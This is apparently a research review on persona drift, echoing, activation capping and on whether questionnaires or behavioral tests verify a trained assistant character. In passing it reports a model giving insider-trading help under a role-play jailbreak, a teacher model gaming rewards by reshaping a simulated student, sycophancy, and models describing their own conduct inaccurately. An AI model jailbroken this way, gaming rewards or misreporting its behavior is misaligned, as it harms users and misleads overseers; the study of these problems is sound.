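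Another problem, echoing, occurs when one speaker takes on the other's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent book a room from another that represented a hotel. In one conversation, the customer began to talk like hotel staff and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Echoing is harder to identify in a medical consultation, because a patient who suggests a diagnosis may sound like a doctor while still acting as a patient.

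Self-conversations can also converge on a few themes. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols in more than 90% of their conversations. Two speakers could follow most of this path while staying curious and warm, so a judge that checked each turn for those traits might miss that the dataset contained much the same conversation thousands of times.

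Finally, a user can give the assistant a good reason to change. In an example from *CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026), a user working on a tweet about recovery asks for "a more casual, approachable tone". The dataset labels this request as drift, but an assistant that stayed formal would be failing to do what the user asked. Reasons are harder to judge when the user doesn't ask for a change. If a user mentions a death in the family after ten playful turns, a playful assistant should stop joking. The assistant has kept its character if it becomes playful again when playfulness is welcome.

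### Characters that exist only in a prompt

Early evidence of drift concerns instructions in a system prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on, and gradually began to follow its partner's.

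The researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it writes the next one, in a smaller LLaMA2 model. The share of attention on the system prompt dropped each time the partner spoke. The two declines occurred together, which does not prove that one caused the other.

Much newer models also drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by having them play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four LLM judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Some of the drop may have occurred because the conversation moved to subjects that gave the student less occasion to show symptoms.

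Prompted characters tend to drift toward the model's usual manner. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models prompted to be sarcastic became less hostile, and models prompted to be cold became warmer over 100 turns. A long dialogue written by a model that is only prompted to be sarcastic may therefore end in the voice of an ordinary assistant. Trained assistants also drift, even though their usual manner is the intended character, so drift must have another cause as well.

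### Measuring distance from the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* measures this second kind of drift inside the network. The researchers prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, over the answers that fitted the role. They subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and an answer's position along it shows how closely the model resembles its default Assistant at that point.

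Next, other models played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The assistants stayed close to their default in coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three assistants and all three models that played the users.

Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near its default. Users moved it away by pressing it to reflect on its own workings, demanding to know what its experience is like, asking for a particular literary voice, or disclosing emotional distress. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell relative to this default, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Long conversations may drift largely because of what users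 come to ask, although what they ask also depends on what the model has said. These results fit poorly with the idea that character wears away steadily as a conversation gets longer.

A model can also recover for the same reason. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen gave out unethical information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to their usual range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

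Distance from the default Assistant only moderately predicts harmful answers. When the researchers assigned a role and then asked a harmful question, the correlation between distance and harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The researchers also tested a remedy, activation capping. If $h$ is the activation at one layer of the network, $v$ the axis and $\tau$ a minimum position, capping replaces $h$ with

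$$h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0).$$

The method raises any answer below the minimum to the minimum and leaves the rest unchanged. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. In the replayed trauma conversation, Qwen still offered support but suggested contact with other people.

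The method preserves the default assistant character, which may not be the one a developer wants. In Llama, sarcasm and irreverence were among the traits least similar to the default. If a developer trained Llama to be sarcastic, capping it along the original axis could suppress that sarcasm. The developer would have to recompute the axis from the retrained model's default before capping. All three models were also fairly small and did not reason before answering, and no real users took part.

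### Self-conversations

Self-conversations are the simplest way to generate long dialogues. Maiya and colleagues stopped theirs after ten turns. Ko and Geiping studied longer ones by having models hold 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one copy of the model arguing in favor and one against. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, and subtracted the average embedding for its topic.

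Debates by different models began in much the same region and then separated, each model moving toward its own area, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. Their score does not establish that these areas are separate. They treat any value above 1 as separation, but their formula cannot give a value below 1, and two models with identical endings would score 2. The plotted paths are better evidence, as are repeated runs of selected debates, which ended in similar places. Models also separated when neither copy had a side to defend.

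The areas correspond to recognizable habits. On a scale from 0 to 1, an LLM judge gave Claude Haiku 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Twenty turns are too few to show that a conversation would stay in such an area, which is what the word "attractor" implies.

When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. If a developer pairs a character with a strong partner to add variety to its dialogues, the character may end up sounding like the partner.

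### Simulated users

A second method has one model play the user. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers wrote five user personas for each area, and a model came up with 20 conversation topics for each persona. Another model then played the user, while the assistant had no special instructions. Unlike a copy of the assistant, a simulated user can be distressed, suspicious or stubborn, so the dialogues can include situations where the assistant is most likely to lose its character.

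The simulated user is also a prompted persona, played by a model trained extensively as an assistant. This may be why Shekkizhar and colleagues found that customers echoed sellers more often than the reverse. Echoing, in which a model drops its assigned role and mirrors its partner, occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of deal. It began on average between the seventh and eighth turns. Reasoning before each answer reduced the rate only slightly, from 38% to 33%. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests did not eliminate echoing.

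Checking whether a dialogue reaches its goal would not remove the bad examples, because about 93% of the conversations ended in a deal and the researchers found echoing among these. Having agents state their role with every message worked better, lowering the rate of echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models they tested.

Leins and colleagues compared several ways to keep their simulated student in character. Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, and others came only when the judges' ratings had moved too far from their starting values.

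| Intervention | Symptom score at start | Score at end | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona repeated, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona repeated, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

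The last column covers the turns after the eighth, when the interventions could begin. For the specific corrections, another model compared the student's recent behavior with its early behavior and wrote a few sentences about what to change. That model used ratings from the same judges who scored the result, so some of the advantage may come from tailoring the corrections to the judges' questionnaire.

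Each correction was visible to the student's model for one reply and did not appear in the transcript. The same method would suit character training, where developers already remove the constitution after it has guided an answer. They could correct the assistant during a long dialogue and keep the corrections out of the transcript. Leins and colleagues did not train a model on such dialogues.

### User turns written in advance

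Graf and colleagues' method, TurnWise, builds conversations without simulating a user who responds. It starts with an ordinary request from an existing dataset, such as one for help with a cover letter. GPT-4.1 writes up to seven other messages from that request, either paraphrases of it or questions on related subjects. It writes each one independently. These messages go before the original request to form a conversation of two to eight user turns, and a model supplies the assistant's answers.

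Since no user message depends on an earlier answer, the user cannot echo the assistant or follow it toward a favorite theme. Graf and colleagues say they chose this design partly to avoid drift, but they did not measure drift, and the assistant could still drift. The user also never objects to an answer or becomes attached to the assistant, so the data contains little of the pressure that *The Assistant Axis* associates with drift.

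The method improved multi-turn answers. Before training on the new data, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's answers in conversation beat its own standalone answers in 30% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on 10,000 TurnWise conversations raised this win rate to 43%, and fine-tuning on a mixture of TurnWise conversations and self-conversations raised it to 42%. Fine-tuning also lowered a score for following instructions from 81 to 77 and one for general knowledge from 67 to 61. Adding 10,000 TurnWise conversations to preference training instead raised the win rate from 35% to 41% with almost no such loss. These results show that practice with several turns is useful, but not whether a character trait would last any longer.

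### Keeping both speakers in role

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) keep a simulated user who responds, but try to make it more stable. Their program builds a persona by choosing at random from lists of ages, occupations, emotions and ways of speaking. One model rejects implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension, and another turns each remaining combination into a short description. Two models then play the client and the responder until another component detects that the conversation has reached a natural end.

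The main addition is that the program stores who said what and relabels the record before every turn, so that each model sees its own messages under "self" and the other model's under "partner". In the comparison condition, the client's model received an ordinary transcript with role labels. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of those conversations, depending on the pair of models, and in none of the relabeled ones. An LLM judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabeled conversations, so using it as a filter would have discarded good data.

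Zero echoing is impressive, but the baseline was weak. Maiya and colleagues' software already swapped the labels in self-conversations, which serves much the same purpose. Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents each kept their own version of the conversation and still echoed. The subject of the conversation may also matter, since Luo and Laban's clients mostly sought advice, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found less echoing in medical consultations than in sales.

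Relabeling reduced persona drift much less, so a model can correctly identify its own lines and still lose its assigned personality. The researchers asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during the conversation, then measured the distance between the answers' embeddings, where 0 means they point in the same direction. Relabeling lowered this distance by 0.006 to 0.042, and DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable change.

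### Rewarding consistency

All these methods change how dialogues are written. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained the model that plays the user. They defined three measures, each based on an LLM judge $J$ that returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 otherwise.

Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the speaker's $T$ lines, $r_t$, with the persona description $P$:

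$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t).$$

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with everything the speaker has said before. A line fails if it contradicts even one earlier line:

$$C_{\text{line}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t).$$

Question-and-answer consistency uses a list of questions about the persona. After each turn, a model answers them from the conversation so far, and the score is the share of answers that match those based on the original description.

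Suppose a simulated patient with social anxiety speaks ten lines. She says in the second line that parties frighten her, in the sixth that she loves them, and in the eighth that they frighten her. Prompt-to-line consistency is 9/10 because only the sixth line contradicts her description. Line-to-line consistency is 7/9 because it counts both the slip in the sixth line, which contradicts the second, and the return to character in the eighth, which contradicts the sixth.

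The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward and scoring every line in the context of the whole conversation. The trained model's score was 58.5% higher than the original model's in open-ended conversation, 37.6% higher when it played a patient and 20.6% higher when it played a student. It also beat versions trained with two simpler methods, and its consistency stayed high in longer dialogues.

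These gains were measured with the same metric that the training rewarded. A human evaluation of ten dialogues supported them, but consistency is hard to judge. Two people agreed about whether a passage was consistent only about 70% of the time, and people agreed with the LLM judge somewhat more often.

### From simulated users to assistants

Abdulhai and colleagues left the assistant's side untrained, so their result does not show that the method would stabilize an assistant. Keeping a simulated user in character is partly the opposite of keeping an assistant in character. A model playing a depressed patient has to resist its training to be cheerful and helpful, and without extra training it often stops sounding depressed after a few turns. An assistant has to keep its trained manner when a user's distress or questions about consciousness draw it away. It is also easier to check whether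 a simulated student still prefers lectures than whether an assistant is still candid.

The same procedure could work with a constitution in place of the persona description, as long as training included the conversations in which assistants drift. Better simulated users may be a more immediate benefit. Abdulhai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simulated student was easily persuaded to adopt a learning style simpler to teach. The teaching model could then earn rewards by changing the student instead of teaching well, which a consistent student would prevent.

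Rewarding consistency can also penalize appropriate change, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. A patient who slowly improves over 60 turns of good counseling would lose points for no longer matching the original description. Rewarding line-to-line consistency would be especially harmful for an assistant. If an assistant gave a wrong dosage in its third answer and corrected it in its ninth, the correction would score 0. Under prompt-to-line consistency, the correction would not lose points if the constitution included honesty about mistakes. The reward should compare an answer with the assistant's traits, not with its earlier opinions or tone.

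Even then, the judge has to recognize when a trait calls for different behavior. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in models that keep a profile of each user. Its method separates what one message suggests from lasting changes to the profile, so a passing remark does not rewrite it. An assistant could treat its character similarly, changing its next answer when a user is grieving without becoming permanently solemn.

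A test of such training would need long conversations with distressed users, which could show whether the assistant keeps its character. It would also need requests like those Kotalawala and colleagues collected, in 15,727 six-turn conversations, which could show whether the assistant still changes its tone when someone asks.

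## Whether questionnaires can verify a trained character

Long test conversations take a lot of work to write and judge. A personality questionnaire takes much less. It is a fixed list of short statements that a respondent rates for accuracy, and researchers turn the ratings into a score for each trait. The questionnaires most often given to language models measure the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe people: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, all beginning "I see myself as someone who".

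*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses the same format with statements about AI assistants, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The model reads the statement in a new conversation, rates how well it describes the model's typical behavior from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and replies with only a number. A model that answers 4 in twenty runs and 5 in ten runs scores 4.33 on that statement. Some statements describe the opposite tendency, such as fitting the length of an answer to the question, so a rating of 2 on one of those counts as 4. The model's verbosity score is the average over all the statements about verbosity, including the reversed ones.

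A questionnaire is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if the result predicts something outside the questionnaire. Suppose an assistant is asked thirty times to rate itself on telling users hard truths, and answers 5 every time. The rating is perfectly reliable, but it is valid only if the assistant also tells users when their poems are weak.

### Three premises

A high score is evidence of a trained character only if three things are true:

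1. The model answers consistently.
2. Its answers reflect a lasting disposition.
3. The disposition shows in ordinary use.

Questionnaires for people rest on similar assumptions, and their results are only loosely related to behavior. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites a review in which people's self-reports and behavioral measures of the same trait correlated at only about 0 to 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. A questionnaire for models should not have to meet a much higher standard.

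### Consistent answers

Post-trained models usually answer consistently when researchers repeat the same question. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training reduced the variation in Big Five scores by 40%. In Contreras's study, the correlations between scores from the first 15 runs and the last 15 were all at least 0.965.

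A model's results can also depend on the questionnaire's format. Contreras also wrote 60 items that each described a situation and offered four possible responses. The models that scored highest on these were not the ones that scored highest on the plain statements about the same topics (the average correlation was −0.07). A developer who switched formats could therefore reach a different conclusion about which model is the most cautious.

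Training can also make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on essays by people whose Big Five profiles were known. This reduced the variation in questionnaire answers by 15% to 33%, but low variation is easy to achieve, since a model that rated every statement 3 would have none. The researchers then told each model to answer as a person with each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. No trained model got all five traits right for more than two of these profiles, and guessing would get one right on average. The best result was three, from a Gemma model without the training.

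### Recognizing what a statement measures

A model might answer a questionnaire consistently because of an underlying disposition, or because it recognizes which trait each statement is about and answers accordingly. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tried to separate these explanations in eight open models.

The researchers used 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. People had earlier rated how well each reply matched their thinking and had filled in questionnaires, so the researchers knew, for example, which replies appealed to agreeable people. They computed how likely each model was to write each reply. An agreeable model should be more likely to write the replies that appealed to agreeable people.

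Two questionnaires about the same traits or values ranked them similarly for a given model, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. Questionnaire results correlated with reply probabilities at only 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the requests and replies don't explain the low correlations.

The models could usually tell what a questionnaire item measured, but they could hardly do this for the replies. A statement about having "a forgiving nature", for example, is plainly about agreeableness. Song and colleagues therefore rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, changing "Is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the original Big Five Inventory, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's ratings. On the rewritten version it explained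 24%, compared with 9% if the items had been grouped at random. The drop was smaller and less certain on a questionnaire about values.

Recognition probably explains much, though not all, of the consistency on the Big Five Inventory. The new items may also be worse. Talking long after everyone else has finished sounds less attractive than being talkative, so a model might rate it lower. But agreement with the reply probabilities rose on average after the rewriting, which would be odd if the items had only got worse.

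### Different tendencies in different settings

Even an accurate self-description may apply to only some of what an assistant does. Liu and colleagues wrote 3,200 scenarios with two sensible options each, such as sorting materials before starting or working from a loose pile. The model said what it would do itself in some scenarios, and advised a user or carried out a task in others.

Within each setting, a model's choices in half of the scenarios had an average correlation of 0.93 with its choices in the other half, so models do have stable tendencies. But the correlation between what a model chose for itself and how it carried out tasks averaged only 0.63. Questionnaires are written in the first person, while users mostly see advice and finished tasks.

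Liu and colleagues also report that questionnaire scores differed from behavior by 22.7 percentage points on average. That figure is hard to interpret because it compares ratings with shares of choices. For example, a self-rating of 4 for caution on a 1-to-5 scale is 75% of the way up the scale, but it isn't a prediction that the model will take the cautious option 75% of the time.

### Do the answers predict behavior?

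Han and colleagues tested whether self-reports predicted the behavior of 12 post-trained models. In one task, a model was told that some of 32 cards would lose it points, and it decided how many to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it would change its answer to agree. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

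Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, at 82%.

The researchers also told models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but the models gave in to users' opinions barely more often. The effect on behavior depended somewhat on how the instruction was written, but even at its largest was less than a tenth of the effect on self-reports.

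Questionnaires can be defended against these results in two ways. First, the Big Five traits were designed to describe people and may not fit language models. Second, Han and colleagues fitted their statistics separately for each model, using differences between system prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. A model with a very stable self-report has few such differences that could predict anything.

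### A questionnaire designed for language models

Contreras's study answers both objections. Its 300 items concern things assistants are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and it compares 25 models. Each model answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis sorted items with similar ratings into five groups: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (original and confident opinions) and verbosity.

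To measure behavior, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary requests five times, which produced 2,500 answers. Three LLM judges rated the answers, except those from their own developers' models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed on the differences between models.

| Tendency | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
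|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so the differences between models were real, but the models' self-reports mostly failed to predict them. Guardedness is the most informative case because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, and people rated it far more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself one of the lowest scores, but people rated it slightly above average.

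Verbosity is a partial exception. People's ratings of it were so noisy that even a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of only about 0.56 with them, so the observed 0.40 is fairly good. However, models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably longer answers (a correlation of 0.12). They were somewhat more likely to end with offers of further help, so the questionnaire score may reflect unrequested extras more than length.

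Each figure in the table is uncertain because it is based on only 25 models. The true correlation for verbosity could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70, and responsiveness could still correlate moderately with people's ratings. The average is more certain, with an upper limit of 0.18. A correlation that low is not unusual for people's self-reports, but it is far too low for a developer to judge whether one particular assistant has become more candid.

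### Why the judges agreed with the models

On responsiveness, self-reports matched the LLM judges' ratings much better than people's ratings. If all three measures reflected a single real quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about 0.3, but it was 0.18.

Contreras checked whether length, formatting or exclamation marks had impressed the judges, but controlling for these did not weaken the judges' agreement with the self-reports. A plausible explanation is that models and judges have learned a common picture of a good assistant. The statements in this group cover nearly everything such an assistant is supposed to do. A model that has learned the picture well would describe itself in those terms and write answers that fit it, and a judge with the same picture would rate those answers highly, though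 people may want something else from an assistant.

The difference could also be partly noise. The judges scored all 2,500 answers but people scored only 300, which lowers any correlation with people's scores. Correcting for unreliable measurement raises the correlation only from 0.18 to 0.26, but the shortfall from 0.3 was itself within the margin of error. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. Still, a developer who validated a questionnaire using only LLM judges would have concluded that it worked well for responsiveness.

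### When self-reports did predict behavior

In June 2026, a team including most of the *Personality Illusion* researchers returned to the question in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that earlier studies had asked questions that were too general. In people, too, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific action, while a stated intention to perform that action correlates at about 0.47.

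They tested 11 models in a 2×2×2 design, meaning that they varied three things with two options each and tried all eight combinations:

- The questions came from either the Big Five or the theory of planned behavior, which concerns intentions and attitudes toward one specific action. An example of the latter is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".
- The model did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a separate one.
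- The researchers created variation either through settings such as temperature or by giving the model one of 30 personas.

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under any of the conditions reported. The specific questions did much better when the answers were still visible in the conversation, with an average correlation of 0.40 over three tasks. That average excludes a fourth task, on implicit bias, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. The table shows the results for the specific questions, without personas. The last column shows whether a model behaved similarly in the two kinds of conversation.

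| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to have produced the behavior it predicted. Its questions described a policy, and models that had just evaluated a policy tended to follow it. Without the questionnaire, the models' answers no longer predicted their tendency to agree with users. For honesty, most of the link between answers and behavior remained, so those self-reports probably reflect something lasting in the model.

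On implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes consistently produced more stereotyped associations. Someone who knew this could use the questionnaire to predict bias, but anyone who took the answers at face value would expect the more biased models to be less biased.

Separate conversations are the relevant test for a developer, because users do not begin by giving an assistant a questionnaire. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive link overall between self-reports and behavior. Personas made self-reports more stable across conversations but did not restore the link in any of the other nine models. But Kocielnik and colleagues put these personas in prompts, so trained characters might do better.

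### Questions that resemble the training data

The first-person statements in Maiya and colleagues' constitutions, such as the humorous assistant's line about playful banter, could be used as questionnaire items with hardly any changes. A model that trains on thousands of self-descriptions built from such statements, and then agrees that it is playful, may only be repeating its training data. The same doubt arose about Hao and Ho's models when they answered questions about copies of themselves.

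Qwen3.8-27B, one of Dhoot and colleagues' risk-averse models, gave the intended answer to nearly every question about its attitudes but usually chose wrongly on the menus of gambles. Testing it with the attitude questions alone would not have revealed this problem.

*BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to avoid this overlap, shows how hard that is. The team objected that others had taken their personality prompts from the same questionnaires they later used as tests. Some of the borrowed statements, such as "You are the life of the party", also made little sense for a language model. The team wanted training data that showed a personality in conversation.

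Small models fine-tuned on Facebook posts by people with known Big Five scores influenced a larger Llama model as it wrote replies in 10,000 everyday social situations. At each step, the program added half of the small model's score for every possible next token to the larger model's score. Each situation received ten replies, one for the high and one for the low level of each of the five traits, for a total of 100,000 short dialogues. When a friend asks how someone is feeling after being helped, the agreeable reply includes "Your kindness and support mean the world to me", and the disagreeable reply includes "I don't need your sympathy or your help."

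The 70-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuned on these dialogues, averaged 5.0 out of 5 on the Big Five Inventory for high traits and 1.3 for low ones. The dialogues contain no lists of traits, so the model could not have copied its ratings from them. However, the instructions named the trait and its level, such as high agreeableness, both in training and during the test. A model hardly needs training to answer accordingly, since the original Llama scored 5.0 and 1.6 with a similar one-line instruction and no fine-tuning. Li and colleagues therefore showed only that a model can answer in character when told which character to play.

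Training data that resembles the questionnaire does not guarantee a good score. Rajput and colleagues included about half of the questionnaire's items, with suitable answers, in the prompts of some of their training data, and the models still failed to reproduce full profiles on the remaining items. But the included items and answers were part of the input, so the models may not have learned to produce such answers themselves.

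### What questionnaires are still good for

A questionnaire can show whether training has changed how a model describes itself. In one model tested in *More Than Just Style* (2026), the share of questionnaire answers favoring feeling over thinking rose from 63% to 83% after training toward feeling and fell to 39% after training toward thinking. The model had no persona in its prompt, so the change came from the training. The researchers then used separate tasks to test whether the model behaved differently.

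An assistant's self-description also matters in itself, because users ask assistants what they are like and may rely on the answers. If an assistant says it will point out a mistake even when the user is pleased with the work, and then doesn't, that is a failure of honesty. A questionnaire is an easy way to find out what an assistant claims about itself.

For either purpose, the questionnaire items should describe specific actions in specific situations, and someone who has not seen the training data should write them. "I tell people when their poem is not ready to publish" is easier to check than "I am candid". The developer can give the model weak poems in separate conversations, have people rate some of the replies, and compare the ratings with the model's answers to the questionnaire. Revealed-preference tests, in which a model has to choose between tasks, avoid self-description.

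## Behavioral tests of a trained character

Models often describe themselves one way and act another, so a developer who wants to verify a character has to observe how the model behaves. Behavior can also mislead. If an assistant trained for candor tells a user that a poem isn't ready to publish, it may be candid in general, or it may be responding to something in the conversation that signaled candor was wanted. The developer therefore needs to test whether the trait persists without such a signal.

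A model that is only acting out a trait can pass some tests much more easily than others. The easiest tests name the trait in the prompt. Showing candor is harder when a user shares a weak poem without hinting at the kind of reply they want, and harder still when the user tells the model to stop pretending. The most demanding tests put the model in an unfamiliar situation where the trait matters but nobody mentions it. For example, a model working on a coding task might find the finished solution in a folder and have to decide whether to tell the user where its answer came from.

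### Choosing between two traits

Maiya and colleagues tested which traits a model prefers without asking it to describe itself. They gave the model a system prompt that named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", drawn at random from a list of about 150, and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user message, and GLM 4.5 Air inferred from the answer which trait the model had chosen.

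The researchers turned 25,000 of these verdicts into Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. If traits $A$ and $B$ have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected probability that the model chooses $A$ is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

With equal scores, the probability is 50%. If $A$ leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.32, so the model should choose $A$ in about 76% of pairings (1/1.32). With a 400-point lead, it should choose $A$ in 91%.

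A list of 150 traits has 11,175 possible pairs, so each pair came up only about twice. But each trait took part in roughly 330 pairings, which is enough to estimate its score to within about 20 points. The method assumes that all the traits fit on one scale, meaning that if a model prefers gentle to formal and formal to arrogant, it also prefers gentle to arrogant.

Before training, Qwen more often chose to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. Training the models for the caring persona made their preferences stronger and more alike. The average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings of the traits. The scores also distinguished similar personas. The protective and caring versions of Llama both moved away from arrogance, but the protective one moved more toward ethics and the caring one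 more toward gentleness.

Maiya and colleagues found that training also suppressed traits opposed to the intended ones, and they conclude that a model learns the spirit of its constitution. Some traits' ratings had to fall, because in the usual Elo system the winner gains the points that the loser loses. The better evidence for their conclusion is that arrogance and similar traits were among those that fell most, although the constitutions describe only the desired behavior.

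Another possible explanation for the agreement between models is that all three learned from answers GLM had written in character, so they may have converged partly on GLM's way of being caring. A useful comparison would be the correlation between models trained for different personas. If it also rose well above 0.44, something other than the caring constitution must be making the models alike.

A model could easily pass this test by acting, because the prompt asks for a trait and names the options. A version of the prompt that tells the model to choose at random is less open to this objection, since nobody would have requested a persistent preference. Even then, the result would show only which of two traits the model favors when it has to adopt one. It might adopt neither if the prompt didn't ask for a trait.

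### Ordinary requests

Maiya and colleagues also used their coherence test on 500 ordinary prompts to compare character training with two other ways of producing the same personas. These were putting the constitution in a system prompt and activation steering, which adds a direction associated with the persona to the model's activations as it generates text. The table shows how often GLM judged the character-trained model's answer more coherent.

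| Trained model compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

Gemma did nearly as well with a system prompt as with training. The difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. When prompted, Gemma seemed to the researchers to exaggerate less than the other two models.

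Steering sometimes went badly wrong. When a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic replied largely in capitals and strung dozens of words together with hyphens. The trained version made fun of the user's internet research, then pointed out that doctors generally get paid whether or not people get vaccinated.

These percentages probably overstate the advantage in a typical pair of answers. They count only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, which tends to exclude close calls. If the researchers had discarded 40% of the pairs (an invented figure), an 89% win rate among the rest would mean that the trained model clearly won only about 53% of all pairs.

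They also tested whether character training made the models less capable, using five standard benchmarks and three personas. The table gives scores for two of the benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a misconception, and MMLU contains exam questions on many subjects.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Protective | Caring | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
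| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

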